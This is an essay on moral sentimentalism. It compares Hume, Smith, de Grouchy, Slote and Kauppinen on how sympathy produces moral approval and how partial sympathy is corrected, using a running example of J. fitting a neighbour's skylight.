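Suppose J.'s sister sees his face fall when the neighbour drives off to the diving course. She perceives only his face, and infers that he is disappointed from her experience of what such expressions go with. At this stage she has only an idea of disappointment, which she takes to be J.'s, and it is like any other belief about him. The inference can also start from the cause of a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Hume's example of someone who sees the instruments laid out for another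 person's surgery and thinks of fear and pain.

Next the idea becomes livelier. Hume holds that each of us always has an extremely vivid awareness of ourselves, and that vividness passes from one perception to others connected with it. J. resembles his sister, as all human beings resemble one another in the kinds of feelings they have, and he is more like her than most people are in country and language. He is also standing nearby, and he is her brother, a blood relation that Hume counts as a kind of causal connection. The stronger these connections are, the more of the vividness of her self-awareness passes to her idea of his disappointment.

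In Hume's theory, an idea is a copy of an impression, such as a feeling, and differs from it only in force. So when J.'s sister has a lively enough idea of disappointment, she is feeling disappointment herself.

Hume cites as evidence men from good families who have little money and go abroad to do menial work among strangers. At home, the people who look down on such a man are both his relatives and his neighbours. Abroad, his relatives are far away and his neighbours are unrelated to him, and he finds the contempt easier to bear. Hume concludes that we catch others' contempt through kinship and nearness, which have their full effect only when the same people are both relatives and neighbours. But as Hume notes, the man hides his origins abroad. The strangers don't know how far he has fallen, so they may feel less contempt for him than his relatives did, and this could explain much of his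 relief without kinship or nearness.

### The double relation

J.'s sister now shares his disappointment, but she hasn't yet approved or disapproved of anyone. Hume calls approval and disapproval "nothing but a fainter and more imperceptible love or hatred". In *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, Sayre-McCord therefore looks for Hume's theory of approval in what Hume says about love.

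Hume explains love together with hatred, pride and humility, by which he means something like shame. A man may be proud of his beautiful house, for example. Thinking of the house leads him to think of himself, because he owns it. It also pleases him, because the house is beautiful, and this pleasure leads to the similar pleasure of pride. Hume calls these two links a double relation, and a change in either one produces a different passion.

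| | The house is mine | The house is someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| It pleases me | Pride | Love for the owner |
| It displeases me | Humility | Hatred of the owner |

Hume uses "love" and "hatred" broadly for pleasant and painful attitudes towards others, including mild ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* illustrates pride and love with Mr Darcy from *Pride and Prejudice*, who is proud of his beautiful estate, and Elizabeth, who loves him when she sees it.

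The same account applies to character traits as to the house. Suppose J. is generous and fits a skylight for his neighbour. A reader who considers the neighbour's pleasure comes, by sympathy, to feel some pleasure herself. Because J.'s generosity caused the neighbour's pleasure, her thoughts turn to J., and her own pleasure leads to the similar but distinct pleasure of approving of him. Sayre-McCord lists two conditions that make such approval moral. The pleasure must come from sympathy and not from self-interest, so the neighbour doesn't morally approve of J. if he likes him only for the free skylight. The approval must also be for a lasting trait of character, so J.'s day on the roof counts only as a sign of one. Disapproval arises in the same way from painful feelings. For example, J.'s sister can come to blame the neighbour for his meanness through sharing J.'s disappointment.

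Interpreters disagree about the last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some take the moral sentiments to be forms of love, hatred, pride and humility, while others think they cause those passions. The encyclopedia itself identifies approval with the pleasure we get from sympathy, so on its reading the double relation doesn't have to produce a further pleasure before we approve. Sayre-McCord's version is more complicated, but it has the advantage of explaining why we always approve of someone for something, whereas we can be cheerful for no reason. If approval arises only through a double relation, it is always directed at a person, for something that the judge sees in a favourable light.

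### Four sources of virtue

Hume finds that every trait we approve of is useful or immediately agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. Generosity is useful to others, and wit is agreeable to them. Industry is useful to the person who has it, and well-founded self-esteem may be agreeable to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Hume offers this claim as a generalisation about what people approve of, not as a definition of virtue. His account improves on Hutcheson's most clearly in the case of prudence. We approve of prudent people even when their prudence does us no good, and Hume can explain this by saying that we sympathise with the benefit to them.

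A drawback of Hume's account is that it makes virtue a very wide category. Intelligence and good judgement please us through sympathy just as industry does, and Hume accepts that the difference between moral virtues and natural abilities is unimportant. Hutcheson had called it foolish to venerate a good memory or a quick mind except for the public good its owner does with it. Many people would agree with Hutcheson when they think of a clever swindler, though Hume can reply that we also sympathise with the victims, who suffer from the swindler's cleverness.

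### Is an idea a faint copy of a feeling?

Hume's account of how sympathy turns ideas into feelings depends on his view that the two differ only in force. Sayre-McCord calls this view implausible, and it does seem wrong. A nurse can think clearly about a patient's agony without being in even slight pain, and someone who is slightly annoyed isn't merely thinking about anger. Hume observes that people can make themselves ill by imagining an illness, but this shows only that ideas can cause feelings.

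Sayre-McCord thinks that weaker claim is enough for Hume to explain approval. Thoughts of other people's pleasures and pains need only cause pleasures and pains in us, which needn't even be of the same kind. But the weaker claim also covers cases that aren't sympathy. Someone may realise that her boss is angry, foresee a difficult afternoon and get a headache. Her idea of his anger has caused her pain, but she hasn't sympathised with him. Hume's original theory easily excludes this case, because her idea of anger hasn't turned into anger. Sayre-McCord also notes that she hasn't put herself in her boss's place. This is a sensible reply, but if Hume relies on it alone, he makes imagining another person's situation essential to sympathy, which brings him much closer to Smith.

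The vivid awareness of oneself is another weak point, because Hume had argued in Book 1 of the *Treatise* that we have no idea of a simple self, and at best an idea of a bundle of perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also distinguishes in Book 1 between the self as it concerns thought and the self as it concerns the passions. That may be enough to solve the problem, since he needs a source of vividness and a bundle of perceptions could presumably be vivid.

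### When sympathy gives way to comparison

Hume knew that other people's happiness sometimes makes us miserable. He attributes this to comparison, our habit of judging things in relation to other things, especially our own situation. In an example that Sayre-McCord discusses, people on dry land would like to enjoy being safe. Imagining sailors in a storm helps a little, and seeing a ship tossed about in the distance helps more because the contrast is more vivid. But if the ship comes close enough for them to see the horror on the passengers' faces and hear friends say goodbye, their pleasure gives way to compassion. Hume concludes that comparison works when our idea of someone's suffering is neither very faint nor very lively. A very faint idea has no effect by comparison, while a very lively one affects us entirely by sympathy.

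Hume can also use comparison to explain malice, a desire to harm somebody who has done us no injury. Hutcheson had thought human beings scarcely capable of it. He imagined a band of pirates stranded forever on a desert island, unable to trouble anyone again, and was confident that everybody would wish them a reformed and happy society. Hume's view of human nature looks more accurate, but his rule about vividness is hard to test, because we often judge how vivid a spectator's idea was by whether he felt pity. Distance gives some independent check, but the rule has exceptions there. For example, people often envy a colleague's promotion more than a stranger's, although the colleague is nearer and more like them.

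Comparison also creates a problem for Hume's explanation of approval. A man with a dark attic may watch his neighbour enjoying J.'s skylight and feel worse. By the double relation, his pain should make him hate J. for being generous. Hume can say that this hatred isn't moral disapproval, because it depends on the man's own situation. Yet Hume uses comparison to explain why conceit is a vice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a conceited person's pride makes us uneasy when we compare it with our own smaller share. If the man with the attic isn't making a moral judgement, it's hard to see why someone who resents a conceited guest is making one. Hume's best reply may be that conceit is disagreeable to the people around the conceited person, and that a spectator disapproves because she sympathises with them.

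### Why a useful house isn't virtuous

A well-designed house can please people who will never live in it, because they sympathise with those who do. This is the same kind of pleasure that somebody's generosity can give us. If approval were simply that pleasure, it would be hard to explain why we don't morally approve of the house. This is another reason to prefer Sayre-McCord's reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, pride and love always have persons as their objects. The house can help cause love, but the love is for its owner or builder.

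Good looks and wealth are harder to exclude. They belong to a person, and they can please us through sympathy with her or with the people around her, so by the double relation they should lead us to approve of her. Hume rules them out by limiting moral approval to traits of character. Sayre-McCord suggests that this separates what is properly a person's own doing from other effects she happens to have. This isn't a good reason, because Hume also counts wit and intelligence as virtues, and people are hardly more responsible for being witty than for being handsome. He could say instead that moral approval is a distinctive feeling, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him. But then he would be relying on a feeling he hasn't explained, which was the trouble with Hutcheson's moral sense. Hutcheson can at least exclude houses and good looks easily, because there is no benevolence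 in them.

The labourer with little to give is also a difficulty for Hume. The landowner has produced ten times as much good for a spectator to take pleasure in, so sympathy alone should lead her to prefer him. Hume has to say that we respond to what a trait usually brings about rather than what it achieved in this case. This is part of the correction he makes through the general point of view.

### Humanity in the *Enquiry*

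In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume leaves out the transfer of vividness from the self to ideas of other people's feelings. He collects the traits that people ordinarily praise, finds that many of them are useful to society, and asks why usefulness should please us. A useful trait is only a means, so if we were indifferent to human happiness, we would also be indifferent to the traits that promote it. He concludes that we must have a sentiment in favour of human happiness, and he calls this sentiment humanity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still appeals to sympathy but treats it as a manifestation of humanity. He also gives more attention to the interests of society as a whole and to the part that reason and reflection play in moral evaluation.

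Hume no longer needs the doctrine that ideas are faint copies of feelings, so objections to it don't damage his later theory. But he also gives up much of his explanation. In the *Treatise*, J.'s sister could feel his disappointment without already caring about him, because the process needed only an idea, a vivid awareness of herself and some connection between the two. In the *Enquiry*, she responds to what happens to others because she already has some concern for them. This concern closely resembles Hutcheson's public sense, which makes us pleased at the happiness of others and uneasy at their misery. But Hutcheson thought we need a separate moral sense to approve of anyone.

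## Smith and Slote on approval as shared feeling

Smith was a student of Hutcheson and a friend of Hume. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he agrees with Hume that sympathy can explain approval without a separate moral sense. But he thinks we sympathise by imagining ourselves in another person's situation, and that we approve when we find that our feelings agree with theirs.

### Changing places

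Smith argues that our senses give us no direct experience of what other people feel. If our brother is on the rack while we are comfortable, we can form an idea of his pain only by imagining ourselves in his place, and we then imagine a copy of our own sensations, not his. Imagining a pain also makes us feel it weakly. Smith's first evidence is that our bodies react to what we see happening to others. We pull back our own leg when we see a blow about to land on someone else's, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope will twist and balance as he does.

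People might do these things by simple contagion, without imagining anything. Smith's observation about anger is better evidence. Until we know what provoked a furious man, he is more likely to set us against himself than against his enemies, because we can picture the danger to the people he is shouting at but not his provocation. If feelings simply passed from one person to another, we should catch his anger at them. Hume could say that we sympathise with those people's fear instead, but he would have to explain why their fear affects us more than the anger we can see. Smith admits that a smile or a sad face affects us at once. He thinks it does so by suggesting that something good or bad has happened, and that the feeling stays faint until we find out what.

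Because sympathy depends on the situation, a spectator can feel something that the other person doesn't. We blush for a rude man who doesn't know he is being rude. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, but we pity him intensely because we imagine being in his condition while somehow still able to judge it with our present reason. A mother who hears her sick baby moan adds her own fears about the illness, though the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. We even pity the dead for lying in a cold grave without sunlight, though this can't trouble them, because we imagine "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies". Smith thinks this illusion causes the dread of death, which makes people miserable but also restrains them from injustice.

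As Sayre-McCord notes, Hume also allows us to sympathise with a feeling nobody has, if we imagine that the other person has it. But a mourner may be sure that the dead man feels nothing and pity him anyway. This is easier to explain if she imagines his situation than if she has to start from an idea of his feelings.

Smith says that when I sympathise with you over the death of your only son, I consider what I would suffer if I were really you, not what I would suffer if I had a son and lost him. I "change persons and characters" with you. He says this near the end of the book, in reply to philosophers who trace every feeling to self-love. My grief would look selfish if I were imagining a loss of my own, but I am thinking only about you. He adds that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth, although he can't imagine himself suffering her pains.

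Sayre-McCord points out that what we feel when we imagine ourselves in someone else's place may depend entirely on how much of our own character we keep. With the man who has lost his reason, we have to keep our own reason, but with the father we are supposed to give up our own character. Smith gives no rule for choosing between these approaches, and the choice affects the verdict on J.'s neighbour. If J. never minded about the lunch, a reader who imagines herself on the roof with her own temper will still resent the neighbour. If she takes on J.'s character as well, she won't mind either, so she can resent the neighbour on J.'s behalf only if she keeps some of her own character.

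### Propriety

Smith separates two moral judgements, one of which concerns propriety, or whether a feeling suits its cause. The spectator imagines the other person's situation and compares her feeling with his. His feeling seems proper to her if the two agree, and improper if his is much stronger or weaker. Smith says that to approve of someone's passions as suited to their objects is "the same thing as to observe that we entirely sympathize with ...". He compares this with approving of opinions. If an argument convinces me, I can't disapprove of your being convinced by it. In the same way, I judge your resentment by my own, because I have nothing else to judge it by.

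The spectator's feelings can't match the sufferer's perfectly, since she never quite forgets that she isn't the sufferer. Smith thinks both therefore make an effort. She tries to take in every detail of his situation, and he lowers his passion to a level she can share, partly by imagining how he looks to her. This is why a friend's company calms him, and a room full of strangers calms him even more. Smith traces the gentle virtues, such as humanity, to the spectator's effort and the virtues of self-command to the sufferer's.

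Sometimes we approve without feeling much. A stranger passes us in the street in great distress, and someone tells us that his father has just died. We approve of his grief even if we are busy and hardly feel anything for him. According to Smith, we know from experience that we would sympathise if we took the time to think about the stranger's situation. He calls this conditional sympathy. It also explains how a tired reader can condemn J.'s neighbour without feeling indignant.

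Smith gives reason a large role in moral judgement. In his view, we form general moral rules by induction, which is a kind of reasoning, from what pleases or displeases us in many particular cases. We make most of our moral judgements by these rules, because our immediate feelings vary too much with health and mood. But he thinks it absurd to suppose that reason could supply the "first perceptions of right and wrong" from which we form the rules.

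The comparison with opinions is not fully convincing, because a person can have a feeling he thinks uncalled for but can't hold an opinion without thinking it true. Two men who envy a colleague's promotion, for example, may each notice that the other feels exactly the same envy and still be ashamed of it. Smith can reply that an impartial spectator wouldn't share their envy. That gives the right verdict, but it also means that finding agreement between our own feelings and someone else's isn't always enough for approval.

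### Merit and the handyman

The other kind of judgement Smith describes is about merit, or whether an action deserves reward or punishment. He explains it in *The Analysis of the Sense of Merit and Demerit*, a chapter of the same book. We see merit in an action when we sympathise directly with the agent's motives and indirectly with the gratitude of the people he benefits. We see demerit when we feel antipathy to his motives and sympathise with the resentment of the people he harms. The judgement about motives comes first. A dentist's patient may resent the pain, but we don't share his resentment if we find nothing wrong with the dentist's motives.

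A reader judging J.'s own conduct can imagine being good with her hands and having a neighbour who keeps asking about his roof, and she can easily share J.'s wish to help. She then imagines being the neighbour with his new skylight and feels grateful for it. Together, these feelings make her think that J. deserves something in return. It makes no difference that the neighbour doesn't seem to have been very grateful, because the gratitude that counts is what she feels when she imagines his situation. Smith also says that it shocks us when people show little sense of what they owe to somebody who has helped them.

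She then imagines sitting at the neighbour's table while J. hammers overhead. She can't enter into the neighbour's willingness to let J. go hungry, so she finds his conduct improper. She also feels resentment when she imagines J.'s situation, and therefore thinks the neighbour deserves some punishment.

Smith can also explain why she thinks some punishments are too severe. If J. refuses to help the neighbour again, she can share the resentment behind his refusal. If he comes back in a storm and rips out the skylight, she can't share his resentment and begins to sympathise with the neighbour. Hume's account of disapproval as a faint hatred doesn't give her a comparable way to judge how angry J. ought to be.

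### Hume's letter of July 1759

Hume heard that Smith was preparing a new edition of his book and wrote to him on 28 July 1759 with an objection. He took Smith to hold that all sympathy is agreeable, and called this the "hinge" of his system. But if sympathy reproduces another person's feeling, Hume argued, it must be painful when that feeling is painful. He gave the example of an ill-humoured man whose constant complaining depresses everyone around him. If all sympathy were pleasant, it would be easy to explain why people enjoy crying at tragedies, and "an hospital would be a more entertaining place than a ball". Hume added that Smith himself had written that sharing grief is painful and that we do so reluctantly.

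Smith had invited the objection by writing that nothing pleases us more than to find other people sharing our feelings, and that we are pleased in turn when we can share theirs. He argued that this pleasure can't come only from having our own feeling made livelier, because a friend's sympathy would then make grief worse, whereas it comforts us. He also denied that the pleasure comes from self-interest, because a man who tells a joke is hurt at once when nobody else laughs, before he could work out any disadvantage to himself.

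Smith replied in a note to the next edition. He said that when we approve of someone's feeling, we share that feeling, which may be pleasant or painful, and we also feel a second emotion when we observe that our feeling matches his. He held that this second emotion is always agreeable and that approval properly consists in it. Sayre-McCord calls the reply reasonable. Muller (2016), in *Sympathy for Whom?*, counts four objections in Hume's letter and argues that Smith's system can answer all of them.

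The reply does account for the hospital case. A visitor may share so much of the patients' pain that she barely notices any pleasure in sharing it. Mourners at a funeral also seem to take comfort in each other's sadness without becoming less sad. But noticing agreement probably isn't always pleasant. A passenger on a shaking aeroplane isn't pleased to see that everyone else is as frightened as she is. Smith could say that she takes their fear as a sign of danger, and that this outweighs her pleasure, but then it is hard to imagine a case that would count against him.

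Smith's own example of the bereaved stranger is a bigger problem. The passer-by approves of the stranger's grief while feeling almost nothing, so he doesn't have two present feelings to compare, and it would be odd if he felt delighted. Smith would have done better to keep his original claim that to approve is to observe agreement, and to extend it to agreement we would have if we thought about the case. He could then use the pleasure only to explain why people want others to share their feelings, and Hume's objection would no longer affect his account of approval. The drawback for a sentimentalist is that observing agreement seems more like having a belief about feelings than having a feeling.

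### What Hume and Smith count as approval

Hume treats approval as a faint love for a person whose character pleases us because we sympathize with the people it benefits. Smith thinks approval depends instead on our sharing the other person's feeling, or knowing that we would share it. Sayre-McCord stresses that, for Smith, it doesn't matter how we came to share the feeling. Two people who laugh at the same joke can approve of each other's laughter without imagining themselves in each other's place.

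Smith can explain our approval of the bereaved stranger more easily than Hume can. The stranger's grief is painful to him and of no obvious use to anybody, so a spectator who sympathises with its effects should feel pain, and by Hume's double relation this should make her dislike him. Hume could say that grief is a sign of an affectionate character, which is generally useful and agreeable. Smith's simpler explanation is that she approves because she would grieve as much if her own father died. He complains that recent philosophers had thought mainly about the effects of our affections and neglected their causes, and Hume was presumably one of them.

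Hume's account works better than Smith's when someone behaves better than the spectator could. A timid man hears of a woman who ran into a burning house to save a stranger. He can't imagine having her courage, but he can easily sympathise with the person she saved, which is all Hume's account requires. Smith says we always measure other people's feelings by our own, which suggests that the timid man should find hers excessive. Smith also says that virtue, unlike propriety, consists in uncommon degrees of sensibility or self-command, and that we admire it with surprise. This describes our reaction well, but it is hard to see how the timid man can recognise her courage as admirable if his own feelings are his only measure.

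According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith applies the idea of propriety to beliefs, jokes and business decisions as well as to conduct. So finding a feeling proper is not by itself a distinctively moral judgement, and Smith relies on merit to explain why some actions deserve praise or blame.

### De Grouchy on the memory of pain

Sophie de Grouchy, who translated Smith's book into French and published her own letters on sympathy with it in 1798, gives more attention than Smith does to how people become able to sympathise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she draws a political conclusion from memory's role in sympathy, namely that privileged people who have missed the "school of pain and adversity" will lack compassion. J.'s neighbour could barely hold a hammer, so he had probably never worked on a roof and couldn't remember what it was like.

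Smith's example of a man sympathising with a woman in childbirth suggests that we can sympathise with pains we have never had. De Grouchy could answer that the man remembers other pains. But rich people also suffer from toothache and bereavement, so they have painful memories too. Her claim is more plausible if it concerns particular hardships, such as going hungry or depending on an employer's goodwill, which people who have never faced them may underestimate. Even then, hardship doesn't always make people kinder, since those who got no help themselves may see no reason to offer it.

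De Grouchy agrees with Smith that we don't have to feel something new each time we judge. She thinks reflection produces general moral sentiments, which we then obey without recalling how we first formed them.

### Slote's empathy with empathy

Michael Slote, a contemporary American philosopher, set out a simpler theory in a 2010 book. People who act out of empathy feel warmly towards those they help. An observer who empathises with them feels warm too, and this warmth is her approval. Slote calls this "empathy with empathy". J. feels for a man who can't mend his own roof, and a reader who catches some of his tenderness thereby approves of him. She doesn't have to notice that her feeling agrees with his. According to the encyclopedia, Slote follows Hutcheson in emphasising benevolence.

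The two envious men are no difficulty for Slote, because their envy has no warmth. But he has to explain why the reader's warmth is directed at J. If she simply caught J.'s feeling, she would feel tender towards the neighbour, as J. did. Slote seems to need something like Hume's double relation to direct her warmth at J. instead.

Disapproval is harder for Slote to explain. Prinz objects that failing to empathise with someone isn't the same as disapproving of him, and doesn't motivate us in the same way. For example, a reader may be unmoved by a stranger's love of stamps but have nothing against him. Slote can reply that an act without empathy shows coldness towards others, and that disapproval is the chill an observer feels in response, which is more than a lack of warmth. This answers the first part of the objection. But if the reader catches the neighbour's coldness, she should feel cold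 towards J., as the neighbour did. A chill also seems more likely to make her avoid the neighbour than confront him. Smith has neither problem, because his reader shares J.'s resentment, which is directed at the neighbour.

Julia Driver, another contemporary sentimentalist, objects that people with weak empathy can still approve and disapprove of things. Slote might reply that they have some empathy, or that they learned their moral opinions from people who have more. He says that approval and disapproval "enter into the making of moral judgments", which may not require everyone to feel something each time they make one. This reply is good enough for someone who merely repeats that cheating is wrong, but it works less well for a man who is furious with cheats and has little feeling for their victims, because his anger looks like disapproval that he feels himself.

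We also seem to approve of people who do their duty without any warmth. Suppose J. had come to dislike the neighbour but fitted the skylight because he had promised to. He would feel no tenderness for a reader to catch, yet many readers would approve of him, and some would admire him more. Slote could say that J. keeps his promise out of some deeper concern for the neighbour, but this needn't be true. He could also say that we approve of the act because a warm person would have done it, but then our approval no longer reflects J.'s own feelings. Smith's answer is better because a spectator can share J.'s determination to keep his word as easily as his kindness, and can admire the self-command it takes.

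The encyclopedia also raises the opposite problem, that we don't approve of everything people do out of empathy. A nurse might give the last dose of a drug to a patient she is fond of, when it could have saved several others she hardly knows. Her tenderness is real, so an empathic observer should catch it and approve. Slote accepts that moral demands are partial, which could help him defend a mother who helps her own child first, but the nurse is much harder to defend. Smith can explain why we object, because his spectator also considers the other patients and shares their resentment, unless the spectator is herself too fond of the nurse's favourite.

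## Correcting partial sympathy

All sympathy is partial to some degree. People sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and more with suffering they see than with suffering they hear about, a bias that psychologists have tried to measure. If moral approval comes from sympathy, it should be just as uneven, yet our moral judgements vary much less than our feelings do.

### Distant virtue and virtue in rags

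Hume raises an objection to his own theory in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section from Book 3 of the *Treatise*. An Englishwoman sympathises more with English people than with Chinese people, but she thinks equally well of the same generosity in either country. Since her esteem doesn't vary with her sympathy, it seems to come from something else. The Hume scholar Rachel Cohon calls this the variability objection.

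Hume first answers that every theory based on feeling has the same problem. Wherever the pleasure comes from, it is livelier when we consider a close friend's virtues than an ancient Greek's, yet we don't conclude that the friend is the better person. This is a fair reply to Hutcheson, whose moral sense also gives us pleasure, but it has no force against Price, who would say that our esteem stays the same because it was never a pleasure. Hume thinks he has already refuted that view, so this answer depends on his earlier arguments against basing morality on reason.

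Hume also considers what he calls "virtue in rags". A generous man in a dungeon can't help anybody, but we still admire him. If we approve of generosity because we share the pleasure of the people it helps, this is puzzling, since he gives nobody any pleasure to share. Hume replies that when we think of a trait that usually helps people, we pass easily in imagination to the thought of the help, without stopping to notice that something prevents it. Similarly, a well-planned house pleases us even if we know that nobody will ever live in it, and an athletic man looks handsome even if he is serving a life sentence. Hume attributes this to general rules, by which he means habits of expecting one kind of thing to go with another.

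This reply only partly solves the problem. Hume accepts that a generous man who is lucky enough to be useful gives us a stronger pleasure than one in a dungeon. But we don't call the lucky man more virtuous, because we know that a change of fortune could make his generosity useless too. The imagination explains why we approve of the prisoner at all, but something else has to explain why we think he is just as virtuous.

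### The general point of view

Hume argues that we judge people by imagining ourselves at "steady and general points of view", not only from our own position. We set aside our own interests and consider how someone's character affects the people who deal with him, whether or not we know them. We also consider what a character of that kind usually does, not only what it has done in this case. Sayre-McCord notes that the relevant people depend on the kind of character we are judging. We judge a parent mostly by the effects on the family, and a statesman by the effects on a much larger public.

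According to Hume, we correct our partial sympathy because we could hardly talk to one another otherwise. Our own situation keeps changing, so a distant stranger may soon be a friend, and other people's situations differ from ours. If we judged people only as they appeared to us at the moment, we would constantly contradict each other and our own earlier opinions. Hume compares this correction with how we talk about looks. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look up close.

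Suppose two benefactors each give the people around them 10 units of pleasure. One lives on the spectator's street, and through sympathy she feels 80% of the pleasure he causes. The other lives abroad, and she feels only 10% of the pleasure he causes. A third man is just as generous but is in prison in her town.

| | Pleasure he causes | Share she receives | What she feels | How she judges him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
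| Benefactor in her street | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| Benefactor abroad | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Generous prisoner | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 |

She might correct the first two feelings by dividing each by the share she receives, since 8 ÷ 0.8 and 1 ÷ 0.1 both equal 10, but she would have to know how biased her sympathy is. She might also ignore her feelings and find out what each man has done for the people around him. Neither method works for the prisoner, who has done nothing for anyone. To judge him at 10, she has to know what men like him usually do when they are free. The table leaves out the faint pleasure she gets from imagining what such men do.

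Hume himself describes another method, in which we imagine being equally close to everyone. A diligent servant may move us more than the Roman patriot Marcus Brutus does when we read about him, but we know that we would admire Brutus far more if we were as near to him. If the spectator imagines living next to both benefactors, she receives a 0.8 share from each and feels 8 for each, so she judges them equal, just as she would if she felt 10 for each. Any share gives this result if it is the same for both men, but at a share of zero she would feel nothing for either and would have no more reason to approve of a benefactor than of a thief. Hume can therefore allow her to reason about distances and still insist that she needs sympathy.

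Hume accepts that our feelings sometimes don't change with the correction. When they don't, we at least learn the habit of "correcting our language". He also doesn't expect corrected judgements to affect our actions very much. A house can displease us because it is inconvenient for its owner, but Hume notes that we might still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

### The impartial spectator

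Smith also thinks that we correct our feelings, but as Sayre-McCord presents his argument, we do so because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Praise for a kindness I didn't do gives me no real satisfaction, because it is in effect praise of another person. Praise from someone biased in my favour doesn't satisfy me either. I would be satisfied to know that a well-informed and impartial spectator would approve of me, even if no actual person ever does. When my interests conflict with somebody else's, Smith says I should look at both with the eyes of a third person who has no particular connection with either of us.

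J.'s neighbour could use this test on himself. At lunch he feels his own hunger but has to imagine J.'s. If he imagines watching the scene as a stranger to both men, he has to imagine the hunger of both, and he will probably find it hard to sympathise with a man who eats while his unpaid helper goes hungry.

Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, argues that "impartial participant" would be a less misleading name for this stranger, who does not add up everyone's satisfactions from outside as an ideal observer would. On his reading of Smith, we imagine being in J.'s place and then in the neighbour's, each time as anyone might, without our own peculiar tastes and loyalties.

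Smith's account handles virtue in rags more easily than Hume's. A spectator can find the prisoner's wish to help people entirely proper whatever its results, so she doesn't have to imagine benefits that never happened. But she still enters more easily into the feelings of people like herself, so Smith needs a correction for distance as much as Hume does.

### An argument from correction

A rationalist can use these corrections against any theory that rests moral judgement on sympathy alone.

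1. A moral judgement follows the corrected view of a person, even when the judge's feelings don't.
2. To correct her view, the judge has to infer effects that she doesn't feel, apply general rules about what such traits usually do, and imagine situations other than her own.
3. Sympathy by itself can't do these things.
4. Therefore sympathy by itself isn't enough for moral judgement.

Hume accepts the first premise, since he says that our corrections "are alone regarded" when we say how virtuous or vicious somebody is. The second seems right at least about the prisoner. Hume could probably accept the conclusion too, because he never thought sympathy could do without fact-finding. The argument threatens his theory only if the spectator also learns through reason that the man abroad ought to count for as much as the man in her street. Sentimentalists can deny this in several ways.

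One response is that reason only prepares the ground for feeling. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, emphasises Hume's remark in the *Enquiry* that reasoning must often "pave the way" for approval. Taylor mentions the killing of tyrants, which people once praised. Their feelings changed when they reasoned from experience of its effects that it was a bad way to get rid of oppressive rulers.

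This reply works for tyrannicide but less well for the benefactor abroad. The spectator already knows exactly how much good he does, and she still feels 1. More facts may not change that. If she then judges him equal to the man in her street, she is judging against the feeling she has rather than waiting for one that her reasoning has prepared.

Hume replies that what we call reason here is really a passion. When our feelings are partial, he observes, we say that reason requires impartiality but that our passions seldom obey. He thinks this "reason" is only "a general calm determination of the passions", based on a distant view or on reflection. The master who loves his servant also has a quiet preference for Brutus, and he mistakes it for reason because it disturbs him so little. This explains how a corrected judgement could influence him, which an inference alone could not do on Hume's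 theory. But a calm passion needn't be impartial. A man may have a settled preference for his own countrymen that never agitates him. The preference for Brutus seems to count as a correction because it is based on reflection, not because it is calm.

Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, goes further and denies that Hume needs us to correct our moral feelings at all. On his interpretation, the thought of a generous character automatically produces the same calm approval in us, wherever the person lives and whatever he achieves, because habit has taught us to connect that type of character with pleasure. He compares this with Hume's example of a man hanging high up in an iron cage. The man knows that he is safe, but he can't help vividly imagining a fall, because he has so often known heights to go with falls. In the same way, we can't help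 imagining the usual benefits of generosity, even when the generous person is in prison. According to Chamberlain, only our other feelings, such as love and affection, vary with distance. He thinks that taking up the common point of view, at least in the *Enquiry*, just means leaving those feelings out of what we say about people's characters.

If this is right, the spectator approves equally of both benefactors from the start, and the 8 and the 1 measure only her affection for them. The second premise also looks weaker, because Chamberlain (2024) argues in *Hume's "General Rules"* that these rules arise quickly and automatically, independently of any other process of reasoning.

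Chamberlain's proposal would explain why it takes no obvious effort to condemn a tyrant on the other side of the world. It is harder to accept as an interpretation of the *Treatise*, because Hume writes there that all sentiments of praise and blame vary with our distance from the person. Chamberlain admits that several passages seem to be against him and bases his case mainly on the *Enquiry*. Relying on habit is also a problem, because habits can mislead us. Someone who has met three dishonest builders from one town may automatically distrust a fourth who is honest. He can discover his mistake only by using reason to check his habit against the evidence.

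### Correction as regulation

Kauppinen instead replies that we correct sympathy by regulating our emotions. He illustrates how this might work with a non-moral example, in which an adult wonders whether *The Fellowship of the Ring* will frighten a child. She can imagine watching the film with a child's emotional responses, feel a make-believe fear, and choose another film, without needing a theory about children.

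On Kauppinen's account, someone can judge J.'s neighbour in much the same way. She imagines being in J.'s position, with the facts as they were and not as J. may have misunderstood them. She also adjusts her emotional responses, as far as she can, to remove the effects of her loyalties and peculiar tastes. This gives her a make-believe anger at the neighbour, which produces real indignation. She needn't have any beliefs about impartial people or infer anything from such beliefs.

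This seems to be the best reply, because the correction produces a feeling, not just a change of language. But the judge still has to adjust the right responses. Kauppinen points out that the judge can't eliminate them all, since an impartial person would still be angry with someone who hit a crying baby. If the neighbour is her brother, she has to set aside her loyalty to him but keep her anger at meanness. If she is judging a mother who feeds her own child first, she probably shouldn't treat the mother's loyalty as a bias. It is hard to see how she can tell these cases apart without some idea of what a bias is.

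People can also regulate their feelings in the wrong direction. According to *Empathy and Emotion Regulation* (2019), they do much of their regulating by dehumanising the sufferer or playing down her pain. The neighbour may have done this at lunch by telling himself that J. couldn't be very hungry. In *Is empathic regulation a moral virtue?*, Songhorian describes regulation as settling the conditions under which an empathic reaction is correct. The neighbour's case suggests that his regulation counts as correction only if he already respects some such conditions.

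Kauppinen could answer that the right responses are those of an unbiased, informed person whose advice the judge would be willing to take. But a snob may take advice mainly from other snobs. Kauppinen can accept this, because he is trying to say what it is to make a moral judgement, not which ones are true. His account shows that someone can correct her sympathy without an explicit inference, but it does not explain why she should want to be impartial.

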